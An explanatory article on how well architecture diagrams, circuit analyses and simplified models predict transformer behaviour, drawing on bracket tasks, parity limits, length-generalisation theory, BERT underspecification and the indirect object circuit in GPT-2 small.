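# Predicting how neural networks behave from architecture diagrams, circuits and simplified models

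## What are these descriptions of a neural network, and what could they predict?

A neural network is a computer program that learns a task from examples. Engineers choose a set of simple arithmetic operations, and a training procedure adjusts the numbers used in them, often billions, until the outputs are good enough. No one writes down the resulting behaviour in advance or can simply read it off the numbers afterwards, so people who want to know what a trained network will do work with descriptions of it. Engineers draw its architecture, the fixed plan of layers and connections. Researchers in interpretability, the study of what happens inside trained networks, draw circuits and build smaller or more readable copies. Users and evaluators say that a model "can" translate or "tends to" flatter. Each of these descriptions leaves out most of the network, and how much any of them reveals about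 behaviour in untested situations is an open question.

### From text to a next token

The dominant design for language models is the transformer, which *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced for machine translation. A tokenizer first splits the text into tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary (about 37,000 tokens in the paper's English-German system). The network turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers (512 in the paper's base model), and adds a second vector that encodes the token's position, so that word order can affect the output.

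The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, each with two parts. The first is a set of attention heads, which move information between tokens. A head multiplies each token's vector by matrices of learned numbers to get a query, a key and a value. The dot product of one token's query with another token's key measures how well they match. The softmax function turns these dot products into weights that add up to one, and the head outputs the weighted sum of the values. The formula is softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V, where Q, K and V are the queries, keys and values, and d is the length of a key. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, give the example "The student chose the class because it was easy", where attention lets the vector for "it" take in information from "class". The second part of the layer is a feed-forward block, which transforms each token's vector separately.

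Each part adds its output to the vector instead of overwriting it, so the vector is a running total, which researchers call the residual stream. After the last layer, one more matrix converts the final token's vector into a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The program picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the computation again for the next one. In most current language models, the computation for each token uses only that token and the ones before it.

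Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, draw out a consequence of all this adding. Apart from a rescaling step, the logits are a sum with one term for each component:

logits = (sum of head outputs)·W + (sum of feed-forward outputs)·W + x·W

Here x is the last token's vector as it entered the first layer, and W is the final matrix. We can therefore calculate what a single head contributed directly to a prediction. But the components are not independent. Each takes the running total from earlier components as its input, so removing one changes the inputs to later ones.

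All the learned numbers start out random. During training, the network processes a stretch of text, and an algorithm compares its probabilities with the token that came next and shifts every number slightly in the direction that would have made that token more probable. The final numbers are the weights. Chatbots go through further training on example conversations and on human rankings of answers. GPT-2 small, an older language model that interpretability researchers often study, has 12 layers with 12 heads each, but this architecture doesn't determine what any of the 144 heads will do.

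### One task, two rules

A much smaller problem makes it easier to see what a description might miss. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers to label strings of round brackets as true or false. Two rules fit the training labels equally well. The equal-count rule accepts a string if it has as many opening as closing brackets. The nesting rule also requires that the closing brackets never outnumber the opening ones at any point, reading from left to right. Subtracting the number of closing brackets so far from the number of opening ones at each position shows which rules three short strings satisfy.

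| String | Opening minus closing, position by position | Equal-count rule | Nesting rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| `(())` | 1, 2, 1, 0 | accept | accept |
| `(()` | 1, 2, 1 | reject | reject |
| `())(` | 1, 0, −1, 0 | accept | reject |

The string `())(` has two brackets of each kind, but its third bracket closes something that was never open. Every string that passes the nesting rule also passes the counting rule, so the rules differ only on strings like this one, which have equal counts but don't nest properly. Of the 16 possible strings of four brackets, two pass both rules, ten fail both and four pass only the counting rule. Among strings with k brackets of each kind, only one in k + 1 nests properly, so at 20 brackets the rules differ on ten out of every eleven strings with equal counts.

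Li and colleagues kept all such strings out of training. Half of their training strings passed both rules and half failed both. (Their strings all have even length, so they would use something like `((()` instead of `(()`.) A network can label all of these strings, and new ones of the same sort, correctly without revealing which rule it follows. New strings of the same sort are in-distribution, meaning that they resemble the training inputs. Strings like `())(` are out-of-distribution because they differ systematically from the training inputs. The distinction also applies to descriptions of networks. If a researcher works out a description from one set of inputs, later inputs are in-distribution for that description if they resemble that set and out-of-distribution if they differ from it systematically.

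The bracket task is partly a toy problem, but nested brackets produce long-distance dependencies like those in natural and programming languages. For that reason, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) chose a richer version of the task, with 20 types of bracket, in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*. Full-size language models also make bracket errors, which *Failure by Interference* (2025) attributes to faulty mechanisms that overshadow sound ones.

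### Four kinds of description

An architecture diagram contains no weights. The diagram by Vaswani and colleagues shows boxes for attention and feed-forward blocks, arrows between them and the number of times the stack repeats. Two bracket networks with the same layers and heads have the same diagram even if one counts brackets and the other checks their nesting. Chris Olah, an interpretability researcher, compares the weights to a compiled program and the architecture to the machine that runs it, as Rabiza reports in *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI* (explainable AI). The architecture limits what a network can compute, as a machine's specification limits its programs. Millière and Buckner note that some limits of this kind have been proved mathematically, but that one cannot reliably foresee all of a model's capabilities before training it.

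A circuit diagram describes how some of a trained network's components perform one task. Rabiza stresses that circuits form during training rather than being marked out beforehand by the architecture, so researchers have to find them. The best-known example is in *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which studied how GPT-2 small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". The circuit has 26 attention heads in seven groups. Among the main groups, some heads detect that "John" occurs twice, others then steer attention away from the repeated name, and a last group copies the remaining name to the output. The account covers only this type of sentence and does not explain how the feed-forward blocks work.

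A simplified model is a description that one can run. Friedman and colleagues took the queries and keys of a trained bracket network, compressed them to a few dimensions, put them back and let the network compute its answers from the compressed versions. A two-line program that counts brackets would also be a simplified model, and a far more readable one. Both give an answer for any string, including strings that nobody considered when building them. The distinction between simplified models and circuits is not sharp, since one can also run a circuit by neutralising everything outside it.

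Each description so far has covered more of the trained network than the one before, or at least more of what it computes. Ascribing an ability or a trait to a network, by contrast, leaves out its internals. The claim "this network can check nesting" is based on the answers the network has given, so one could make it about a system whose weights are secret. Millière and Buckner borrow a distinction from cognitive science between performance, which is how a system does on a test, and competence, the underlying capacity that the test is supposed to reveal. A perfect score on `(())` and `(()` is performance, and it is some evidence that the network can check nesting, but a network that only counts parentheses would have earned the same score. What "can" and "tends to" mean for a model is itself disputed.

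### Ablation and faithfulness

Researchers test descriptions of a network's internal workings mainly by interfering with them. Ablating a component means removing or neutralising it to see how the network's output changes. Li and colleagues did this in a bracket network by forcing a head to spread its attention evenly over the string, which wipes out whatever pattern it had. One can also set a component's output to zero. Wang and colleagues found that this gave noisy results, perhaps because later components rely on a head's usual level of output, so they replaced the output with its average over a set of reference sentences. An interchange intervention replaces a component's output with its output on another input, for example by using a head's output on `((()` while the network processes `(())`.

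Faithfulness is the degree to which a circuit or simplified model matches the original network, and a faithfulness score means little without knowing the inputs and the measure used. Wang and colleagues measured the difference between the logits of the two names, averaged over sentences from 15 templates. The average was 3.56 for the whole model and the circuit's differed by 0.46, so they reported that the circuit achieved 87 per cent of the model's performance. Friedman and colleagues measured, among other things, how often the simplified and original networks made the same prediction.

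Suppose a bracket network follows the nesting rule, and someone proposes the counting program as its simplified model. The two agree on every in-distribution string, so the program is perfectly faithful on those strings if faithfulness is measured by matching predictions. But they always disagree on strings like `())(`.

### What a description could predict

Interpretability researchers usually use a description to predict the effect of an intervention, such as how much accuracy drops when they remove a particular attention head. They could also use it to predict the network's output on a particular new input, the rule the network follows over a whole class of inputs, or its error rate on a specified mix of inputs. A description that predicts the effects of interventions well can still predict these other things badly.

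The main reason is that researchers usually intervene on familiar inputs. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with an imaginary system that translates English into Spanish. In its training data, every doctor is a man and every man is a doctor. One neuron causes the masculine article "el" to appear in the output. A researcher might say that the neuron stands for "doctor" and predict that "el" will vanish when the neuron is off. The prediction would be correct, but it would also be correct if the neuron stood for "male". No experiment on these data can distinguish the two readings, although a sentence about a male nurse could. Similarly, if flattening a head's attention ruins a bracket network's accuracy on `(())` and `(()`, then the network needs that head for something, but the result doesn't show which rule the network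 follows, because both rules require it to keep track of brackets.

Networks also compensate for damage. When Wang and colleagues disabled all the heads that normally copy the name, the logit difference fell by only 5 per cent because other heads took over the copying. How much a network compensates may depend on the input. In Li and colleagues' bracket networks, an ablation's effect on familiar strings correlated only weakly (0.24) with its effect on unfamiliar ones. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, lists as a general limitation that an intervention that steers one model may fail in another model or setting.

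Running a network shows what it does on a single new input, without any description of how it works. *Pando* (2026) therefore scores interpretability methods by how much they improve predictions of unseen behaviour over baselines that use only the model's inputs and outputs. A plausible account of the model's internals may not improve these predictions. But one output doesn't show which rule a network follows. A network that rejects `())(` might be checking the nesting, or it might reject every string that ends in an opening bracket. Testing a string such as `())(()`, which is badly nested but starts with an opening bracket and ends with a closing one, would separate these two rules, though other shortcuts would still fit the result.

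Error rates raise a separate difficulty because they depend on the inputs people give the network, so knowing its rule exactly isn't enough to predict them. If proper nesting is the standard, a network that only counts is never wrong on in-distribution strings and always wrong on strings like `())(`. Its overall error rate is the share of such strings among its inputs, which might be 2 per cent in one setting and 40 per cent in another.

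Wang and colleagues' study of GPT-2 small is a similar case. On their original sentences, the model preferred the wrong name 0.7 per cent of the time. Their circuit depends on detecting the repeated name, so they expected the model to do worse if both names occurred twice. To test this, they inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day". The model then preferred the wrong name 23.4 per cent of the time, against 0.4 per cent when the extra sentence used the name that was already repeated. They got the idea for the test from the circuit, but had to run the model to find the rate.

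## What does the architecture alone settle about behaviour?

Most readers see an architecture as a diagram in a research paper, and these diagrams follow few conventions. Marshall, Jay and Freitas (2021), in *Structuralist analysis for neural network system diagrams*, sampled 114 papers from machine-learning and language-processing conferences held between 2016 and 2018 and coded the features of 40 diagrams from them. Arrows appeared in 92.5 per cent of the diagrams. Dimensions were missing from 52.5 per cent, so a reader couldn't tell the size of the vectors, and only 10 per cent showed the mathematical operations in symbols. None used an existing formal diagram language, such as those used in software engineering. One person did all the coding and the sample left out computer-vision conferences, so the percentages are rough.

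Readers also disagree about what a diagram means. In *How Researchers Use Diagrams in Communicating Neural Network Systems* (2020), Marshall, Freitas and Jay interviewed 12 researchers and data scientists and showed them published examples, some of which represented vectors as short rows of circles. One participant took the number of circles literally: "If you have four, it means you have four." Another thought the real vector must have far more than four dimensions, and several would have checked the text. Two participants wanted diagrams to include implementation details such as training settings, and the other ten thought them unnecessary.

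The best-known diagram of all has gaps too. Abbott (2024), in *Neural Circuit Diagrams*, went through the figures and equations in which Vaswani and colleagues presented the transformer. They leave unclear where the queries, keys and values come from, and along which axis softmax operates. The second gap matters because a head that applied softmax across the numbers in a vector, instead of across the tokens, would be a different network. Abbott's alternative is a graphical language that draws every axis explicitly and lets each part of a diagram correspond to a module of code. (Despite the name, these diagrams depict architectures, not circuits of the sort that Wang and colleagues found in GPT-2 small.)

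Even a perfect architecture diagram omits the network's weights. It is therefore what Piccinini and Craver (2011), in *Integrating psychology and neuroscience*, call a mechanism sketch, a description of a mechanism that leaves out some of its structural aspects. They were writing about psychology, where on their view a theory that divides memory into storage and retrieval would be a sketch, and neuroscience could complete it by finding the parts that store and retrieve memories.

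An architecture diagram shows a network's parts and how they connect, but without the weights it doesn't show what each part does. We can therefore use it to predict only what would be true under any set of weights.

Philosophers dispute whether every functional account is a mechanism sketch. According to *Revisiting the mechanism sketch argument*, functional analysis is distinct from mechanistic explanation if tasks are constituted independently of mechanisms. The tasks in the rest of this section are independent in this way. For example, the rule for nested brackets doesn't mention neural networks, and we can ask whether any network that fits the sketch would follow it.

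### Two predictions that need no weights

Take a transformer that adds no position vectors and lets every token attend to every other. Give it "dog bites man", followed by an end marker from which the network reads its answer. In the first layer, a head's output for the end marker is a weighted sum of values. Each weight depends on the end marker's query and one token's key. "Man bites dog" supplies exactly the same keys and values, and the order of the terms doesn't affect a sum, so the end marker gets the same vector in both sentences. By the same reasoning, so do "dog", "bites" and "man". The second layer therefore starts from the same vectors as before, in a different order, and the argument repeats up to the last layer. Whatever the weights are, the network gives both sentences the same answer. (If it read its answer from the last word instead, it could at least tell that one sentence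 ends in "man" and the other in "dog".)

A causal mask, which stops tokens from attending to later ones, breaks this symmetry. "Bites" can then take in information from "dog" in the first sentence and from "man" in the second. But this difference can reach the end marker only in the second layer, because in the first layer the end marker attends to the words' starting vectors, which are the same in both sentences. So a network with a mask and no position vectors needs at least two layers for its output at the end marker to depend on word order.

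The other prediction concerns how sharply a head can focus. Suppose that all of a head's scores, the numbers that go into softmax, lie between −B and B. A token gets the largest possible share of attention among n tokens when it scores B and all the others score −B:

e^B / (e^B + (n − 1)e^(−B)) = e^(2B) / (e^(2B) + n − 1) ≤ e^(2B)/n

With B = 1, one token among 10 can get at most 45 per cent of the attention, and one among 1,000 at most 0.74 per cent.

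The value of B comes from the weights, so the architecture determines only the form of this limit. B doesn't have to be very large for a head to focus well. Scores between −3.5 and 3.5 are enough to give one token out of 1,000 half the attention, and for a million tokens the range is about −6.9 to 6.9. But training fixes the weights, and users can always supply a longer text. If the scores stay within a fixed range, the attention that any one token can get shrinks towards zero as the text grows.

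### Parity and nested brackets

Hahn (2019), in *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models*, used the second prediction to derive a limit on what transformers can compute. One of his test cases was parity, meaning whether a string of 0s and 1s contains an even number of 1s. Flipping any single bit changes the answer.

Hahn bounded how far changing one symbol in a string of n symbols can move the network's output. In the first layer, the vector at the changed position may move a lot, but the other positions each give it an amount of attention at most proportional to 1/n, so their vectors move only by a similar amount. The feed-forward blocks are smooth functions that can magnify a small change only by a limited factor, and the number of layers is fixed. The vector that produces the answer therefore moves by at most C/n, where C depends on the weights and the number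 of layers but not on n. For long strings, the network has to give nearly the same probabilities to an odd string and an even string that differ in one symbol. Hahn showed that its predictions for parity become no better than chance as the strings get longer.

The argument for nested brackets is similar. With two types of bracket, a closing bracket must match the type of one particular opening bracket, which may be far back in the string. Changing that opening bracket from `(` to `[` changes which closing bracket is correct but hardly changes the network's output. The network's average loss, which measures how much probability it fails to give to the correct next symbol, therefore stays above the best achievable loss by some fixed amount.

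Hahn got a stronger result for hard attention, a simplified version in which each head reads only the token with the highest score. Fixing a small share of the input symbols can make the heads attend to those symbols, so that the answer depends on only a limited number of the others, however long the string is. Since parity depends on every symbol, the network must misclassify some long strings. Hahn showed that the same is true for checking whether brackets of a single type are correctly nested. The argument doesn't rule out tasks such as checking that a string contains only 1s, where a head only has to look for a 0.

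For ordinary soft attention, however, the theorem limits the network's confidence, not its accuracy. A network that always gives the correct answer a probability of 0.500001 is right every time if we take the more probable answer as its output. Hahn also noted that the limits apply only to sufficiently long inputs. For any given maximum length, there is a transformer that handles every string up to that length perfectly, so he didn't regard the results as conclusive evidence of practical limitations. He suggested that the limits may matter little for natural language, because people rarely nest clauses deeply and struggle to understand sentences with deep nesting.

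Chiang and Cholak (2022), in *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention*, exploited the gap between confidence and accuracy by choosing weights by hand. Their network has two layers and recognises whether the number of 1s, k, is odd. Each token's vector starts with its position i divided by the length n, and with a number that alternates between +1 and −1 from one position to the next. The computation then has three steps:

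1. A head in the first layer spreads its attention evenly, so its output includes the average number of 1s, k/n.
2. The feed-forward block marks the token at position k. Apart from a factor of 1/n, it computes max(0, k − i − 1) − 2·max(0, k − i) + max(0, k − i + 1), which is 1 if i = k and 0 at every other position.
3. In the second layer, one head attends more to odd positions and another more to even ones. The sign of the difference between them shows which kind of position has the mark.

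For the string `01101`, k is 3, so the mark falls on the third token and the network outputs "odd". The network made no mistakes when Chiang and Cholak ran it on random strings of up to 1,000 symbols, but its confidence was as low as Hahn's theorem requires. At n = 1,000, their formula gives the correct answer a probability of at most 0.5000005.

Layer normalisation, the rescaling step in standard transformers, can magnify a tiny difference, so they could use it to raise this confidence as far as they liked. This works only if the step divides by the exact spread of the numbers in a vector. Practical implementations add a small constant to prevent division by zero, which means the confidence again falls as the input gets longer.

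Later work has largely concerned such details. In *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers*, Kozachinskiy, Steifer and Wałęga (2026) object that earlier constructions for parity depended on unrealistic choices, such as Chiang and Cholak's position value i/n, which changes with input length. They give a four-layer construction that has soft attention, no layer normalisation and position vectors that don't depend on input length, and that works with or without a causal mask.

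They also prove that one layer is never enough for parity. Their proof uses average sensitivity, which is the number of positions where flipping the bit would change the answer, averaged over all strings of length n. Parity's average sensitivity is n, but that of any function a one-layer transformer computes grows no faster than √n, apart from logarithmic factors. A one-layer network can compute a majority vote, for example, because a single bit matters only when the vote is nearly tied.

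Whether a transformer can compute parity therefore depends on its type of attention, its number of layers and how it handles position. A published diagram may well omit some of these details. Abbott notes that even the order of normalisation steps can be missing.

### Writing out the steps

The limits above apply to networks that answer immediately. A language model can also write intermediate tokens and read them back (chain of thought), which makes parity much easier. Given `1101`, a model can write the running parity after each bit, with 1 for odd: 1, 0, 0, 1. Each new token depends only on the last one written and the next bit of the input.

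Without such steps, transformers are quite limited: according to the survey in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), essentially all known results place them within a class of problems called TC⁰. Circuits can solve these problems with a fixed depth, gates that can take majority votes, and a size that grows only moderately with the input. With steps, a transformer's power depends on how many it can write. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) proves that a number of steps proportional to the logarithm of the input's length adds little, but a number proportional to the length is enough to recognise every regular language. A regular language is a set of strings that a machine with a fixed amount of memory can recognise, and parity is one example. *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026) summarises the result for larger numbers of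 steps: if the number can grow as any polynomial in the length, transformers can solve exactly the problems in P, the class that computer scientists usually treat as feasible. With no limit on the number of steps, they can simulate any computer program.

In the proofs, the transformer typically uses the tokens it writes as memory. It records the state of the machine it is simulating, reads the record back and computes the next state. If a program cuts off the output after one token, the transformer loses most of this computational power, even though its architecture and weights are unchanged. So what an architecture can compute also depends on how people run it. Merrill and Sabharwal note that their proofs show that suitable weights exist, not that training would find them, a caveat that applies to constructions in general.

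### From what a network can compute to what it learns

Chiang and Cholak trained transformers on parity with the same number of layers and heads, and the same position vectors, as their hand-built network. None learned the task under any setting they tried. To see why, they varied the one weight in the hand-built network that is responsible for computing k/n. The loss was lowest at the correct value, but it rose and fell so rapidly around it that an algorithm that adjusts weights in small steps would have trouble reaching it.

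*Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* (Hahn and Rofin, 2024) proves that a transformer which fits a highly sensitive function must sit in a very steep minimum, where small changes to the weights ruin its performance. In the paper's experiments, training on longer strings made the landscape around the solution steeper for parity but not noticeably for majority. Writing out intermediate steps makes the landscape much less steep, according to *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (2025). That paper also identifies multiplication and finding the median as tasks with the same kind of sensitivity.

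Reasoning from the architecture has also led to a successful repair. Chiang and Cholak tested the FIRST task, in which a network reports whether a string starts with a 1. Networks learned it easily on short strings, but those trained on strings of length 10 did hardly better than guessing on strings of length 1,000. The dilution of attention would explain this, since scores high enough to pick out the first of 10 tokens are too low for 1,000. Multiplying the scores by log n lets their range grow with the input, so the limit e^(2B)/n no longer shrinks. With this change, networks trained on short strings handled the long ones perfectly. The change also improved an English–Vietnamese translation system trained only on sentences of up to 20 tokens, raising its score on longer sentences from 11.4 to 12.4 on BLEU, a standard measure of translation quality. When training and test sentences had the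 same mix of lengths, the change made no significant difference.

FIRST is a single task. Researchers have tried to predict which tasks in general will extend to longer inputs by writing programs in the style of a transformer. *Thinking Like Transformers* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2021) introduced a small programming language called RASP. Some of its operations treat each position separately, as a feed-forward block does. Others select a set of positions and average over them, as an idealised attention head would. One can work out from a RASP program how many layers and heads a transformer would need to run it, and Weiss and colleagues found that this helped predict how many trained transformers needed.

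But a RASP program for a task isn't evidence that a network will learn the task. Parity, for example, is easy to write in RASP but hard for transformers to learn. In *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?*, Zhou and colleagues (2023) therefore defined a restricted version, RASP-L, meant to include only operations that transformers learn easily. They conjectured, roughly, that a transformer trained on a task will also handle longer inputs if a short RASP-L program solves the task at every length.

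The conjecture fits Zhou and colleagues' experiments, which *Looped Transformers for Length Generalization* (2024) summarises. Trained transformers generalised to longer inputs when counting, sorting, finding the most frequent token and copying a string without repeated tokens. They failed to do so on addition, parity and copying a string with repeats, for which nobody knew a RASP-L program. Copying is easier to program when no token repeats, because the program can find the token it has just copied in the original string and copy the one after it. With repeats, that token may appear in several places, so the program has to keep track of its position in some other way. Zhou and colleagues also used the conjecture to get transformers to generalise well to longer inputs on parity and addition, which they describe as the first strong results of this kind for transformers trained from scratch.

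One reason for caution is that the conjecture's negative predictions depend partly on how hard people have looked for a program, since not knowing of one doesn't prove that none exists. *How Far Can Transformers Reason?* (2024) gives another reason, which is that a short program's existence probably doesn't make a task easy for a large transformer. A small transformer might find such a program by chance, but a large one starts training with many computations mixed together chaotically.

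The C-RASP framework deals with the first of these problems. C-RASP, short for Counting RASP, is a language whose programs count how many positions so far meet a condition and compare the counts. Its mathematics is well understood, so researchers can often prove that a task has no C-RASP program, as they have for parity. *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (Huang et al., 2024) showed that if a task has a C-RASP program, an idealised learner trained on longer and longer strings will settle on a solution that extends to all lengths. *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (2026) stresses that this guarantee applies to the idealised learner in the limit, and that ordinary training might behave differently.

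The predictions have mostly held. *Born a Transformer -- Always a Transformer?* (2025) reports that, across a range of algorithmic and formal-language tasks, networks generalised to longer inputs only on the tasks that have programs in a version of C-RASP that can use positions. All the tasks that Zhou and colleagues studied are in TC⁰, so the older theory of what transformers can express couldn't have predicted which of them networks would fail on.

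More recently, *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization* (2026) trained transformers on a collection of regular languages, using strings of up to 200 symbols, and tested them on strings of up to 500. Accuracy stayed high for languages in C-RASP and fell steadily with length for languages outside it. The published average for each language covers the five best of the training runs that reached 100 per cent accuracy at lengths seen in training, so the results describe networks that had already learned the task and don't show how often training reaches that accuracy.

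The framework also doesn't specify how long the training strings must be. *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (2026) calls C-RASP the most predictive account of length generalisation its authors know of, but points out that no algorithm can work out a sufficient training length for every C-RASP program. For example, parity is outside C-RASP, but a related language, PARITY_k, is inside it for every whole number k. The theory therefore predicts that transformers will generalise to longer strings on PARITY_k however large k is, even if the necessary training strings would be impractically long. The paper proposes computable bounds to close this gap.

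For the bracket networks in the previous section, the equal-count rule and the nesting rule can both be checked by comparing counts of brackets. Both rules therefore have C-RASP programs, and the framework predicts that a network could extend either of them to longer strings. It doesn't predict which rule the network will learn if the training strings fit both.

### One architecture, many networks

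The choice between two such rules can depend on chance. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned Google's language model BERT 100 times on MNLI, a collection of sentence pairs in which the task is to decide whether the first sentence implies the second. All 100 versions had the same architecture and started from the same pretrained weights. They differed only in the random starting weights of a small final classifier and in the random order of the training examples.

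On MNLI's standard test, the versions all had accuracies between 83.6 and 84.8 per cent. McCoy and colleagues then used a harder test, HANS, with pairs that mislead a model if it relies on shared words. For example, "The doctor visited the lawyer" doesn't imply "the lawyer visited the doctor", although both use the same words. On pairs with subject and object swapped like this, accuracy ranged from 0.0 to 66.2 per cent.

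BERT has position vectors, so its architecture lets it use word order. Yet some of these networks treated the swapped sentences much as the order-blind transformer would treat "dog bites man" and "man bites dog". Scores on the standard test were almost useless for predicting this, because relying on shared words usually gives the right answer there.

The differences seem to be more than noise around one solution. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes a later analysis that grouped the same 100 networks by whether their weights could be connected by a path that avoids high loss. This produced almost the same two groups as sorting the networks by their scores on a set of HANS pairs with shared words. Networks that used syntax were in one basin of the loss landscape, and those that relied on word overlap were in another.

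D'Amour and colleagues named the general problem "underspecification" in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020). A training procedure is underspecified if it can produce many networks that do equally well on held-out data from the training distribution but behave differently elsewhere. They found this in image recognition, medical applications and language processing. On this view, the ambiguous bracket strings are an extreme case of a common problem. The 270 bracket networks that Li and colleagues trained also gave different outputs for unfamiliar strings.

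A larger network can vary more between training runs than a smaller one. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) fine-tuned BERT-base and the larger BERT-large 1,000 times each to recognise paraphrases. The standard deviation of the error rate between runs was 0.80 percentage points for BERT-base and 2.24 for BERT-large.

Part of this variation comes from the test itself, because two equally good networks will make different mistakes on a finite set of questions. After correcting for that, the paper estimates standard deviations of 0.21 points for the smaller model and 2.08 for the larger. Nearly all of the smaller model's variation therefore came from the test, while most of the larger model's reflected real differences in quality. The inputs were in-distribution, so these figures don't show how far the networks would diverge on out-of-distribution data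 such as HANS.

The experiment shows that making a model larger doesn't guarantee consistent behaviour, but it can't establish a trend because it covers one task and only two model sizes, both tiny by current standards. The fine-tuning data matter as well as the seed. Even training on a narrow task can change how a language model behaves on unrelated tasks, while its architecture diagram stays the same.

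## Does a circuit found on some prompts hold on others?

A circuit describes one trained network, so it can show how networks with the same architecture diagram differ. But researchers find circuits by running a network on prompts they wrote for the purpose, and a circuit that matches the network on those prompts may not match it on others. The most studied example is the indirect object circuit that Wang and colleagues found in GPT-2 small.

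### Finding the indirect object circuit

Wang and colleagues studied how GPT-2 small picks the indirect object of a sentence, such as "Mary" in "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". They scored the model by subtracting the logit of the subject, "John", from the logit of "Mary". A positive score means that the model gives "Mary" a higher probability than "John", but "Mary" may still be an unlikely output. On average, GPT-2 small gives the correct name a probability of only 49 per cent. The circuit therefore explains how the model chooses between the two names, but not why it produces a name at all.

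They then built contrasting sentences from the same templates, with three different names in each, such as "When Alice and Tom went to the store, Paul gave a drink to". Because no name repeats, these sentences have no single correct answer.

The search itself relies on a kind of interchange intervention. The researchers ran the model on an original sentence but replaced one attention head's direct contribution to the logits with its contribution on a contrasting sentence. If the gap shrank a lot, the head was passing on information that the task needs. After trying every head, they worked backwards, looking for heads that influence the ones they had already found:

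1. Three name mover heads do most to raise the gap. From the end of the sentence, they attend mainly to "Mary" and copy the name they attend to into the output.
2. Four S-inhibition heads (S for subject) affect where the name movers attend. They read from the second "John" and steer the name movers away from both mentions of him.
3. Duplicate token heads and induction heads supply the S-inhibition heads with the position of the first "John". Duplicate token heads look back from the second "John" to the first. Induction heads look at the word after the first "John", which they can find because previous token heads have copied "John" there.

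The last two of the seven classes are negative name movers, which lower the score of the name they attend to, and backup name movers, which take over the copying if someone disables the regular ones. The researchers summarised the circuit as an algorithm: list the names in the sentence, remove every name that occurs more than once, and output the name that remains.

The circuit's faithfulness of 87 per cent, or (3.56 − 0.46)/3.56, comes from ablating every head outside it, using averages over the contrasting sentences.

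A simpler circuit without the backup and negative heads did about as well, so the researchers added a harder test. They removed the same heads from the circuit and from the whole model, then compared the gaps. The two gaps stayed close when they removed random sets of heads or whole classes of heads. But when they searched for sets that would make the gaps differ, they found some that produced a difference of up to 3.09, almost the size of the model's original gap. So the circuit doesn't predict the effect of every intervention, even on the original kind of sentence.

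### Repeating the other name

The algorithm gives no answer if both names occur twice. Wang and colleagues had shown that the model often gets such sentences wrong, but they hadn't run the circuit on them. Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) ran it in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, after adding "Mary was happy" before the part about the drink. A third set of prompts also includes "Mary sat on a bench", so that "Mary" occurs three times. They expected the circuit to output "John" on these prompts because they assumed that it suppresses the most repeated name.

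The table shows the average logit gaps. The extended circuits in the last column come from a later step.

| Mentions of "Mary" | Whole model | Original circuit | Circuit ÷ model | Extended circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 3.484 | 3.119 | 0.895 | – |
| Two | 2.118 | 2.722 | 1.285 | 1.621 |
| Three | 1.227 | 3.174 | 2.586 | 0.974 |

The model's gap shrank with each repetition, though on average it still favored "Mary". The circuit's gap hardly changed. Someone relying on the written algorithm would have wrongly expected the model to fail, while running the circuit in place of the model would have wrongly suggested almost no difficulty.

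Nainani and colleagues call the cause "S2 Hacking", where S2 is the second mention of the subject. In the original sentences only "John" is repeated, so the circuit includes the connections that detect the second "John" but none that would detect a second "Mary". The test ablates everything outside the circuit, which removes the evidence that "Mary" is repeated too. The remaining heads detect only the repeated "John", suppress that name and output "Mary". In the whole model, one of the S-inhibition heads attends about equally to the second "John" and the second "Mary". The circuit's high score is therefore a by-product of the test and doesn't reflect how the model handles these sentences.

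To find out how the model does handle the new sentences, they repeated the search on them and found the same 26 heads. The search added only connections that carry information from the extra mentions of "Mary". It added 10 connections to the original 110 for one extra mention and 20 for two. With these connections, the circuit's gap falls along with the model's.

The paper concludes that the circuit generalises surprisingly well. The list of heads does carry over, so someone who wanted to intervene on the new sentences would have known where to start. But nobody could have used the original circuit to predict how much the model's performance would drop. The extra connections that explain the drop were found only by patching the model on the new sentences. The paper also doesn't fully explain how the model chooses between two repeated names. It finds that the model does better when the correct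 name comes first in the sentence, and that one head tends to attend to whichever name came first, but it leaves the rest to future work.

### What a faithfulness score measures

Even on the original sentences, the score of 87 per cent depends on how one runs the test. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust*, tried several reasonable variations. They ablated single connections instead of whole heads, replaced outputs with those from one contrasting sentence instead of an average, and ablated at every token instead of only outside the positions the circuit specifies. Some combinations gave scores above 100 per cent, meaning the circuit preferred the correct name more strongly than the model did. This happened even when they ablated single connections at specific positions, the version that best represents the original hypothesis.

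The score also depends on whether we average the gaps before or after calculating percentages. Suppose the model's gaps on two sentences are 4 and 0.5, and the circuit's are 3.2 and 1. The average gaps are 2.25 and 2.1, so the circuit scores 93 per cent. If we calculate a percentage for each sentence first, we get 80 and 200 per cent, which average 140 per cent. Wang and colleagues averaged the gaps first. Miller and colleagues found that calculating the percentages first gave substantially higher scores on the real sentences too.

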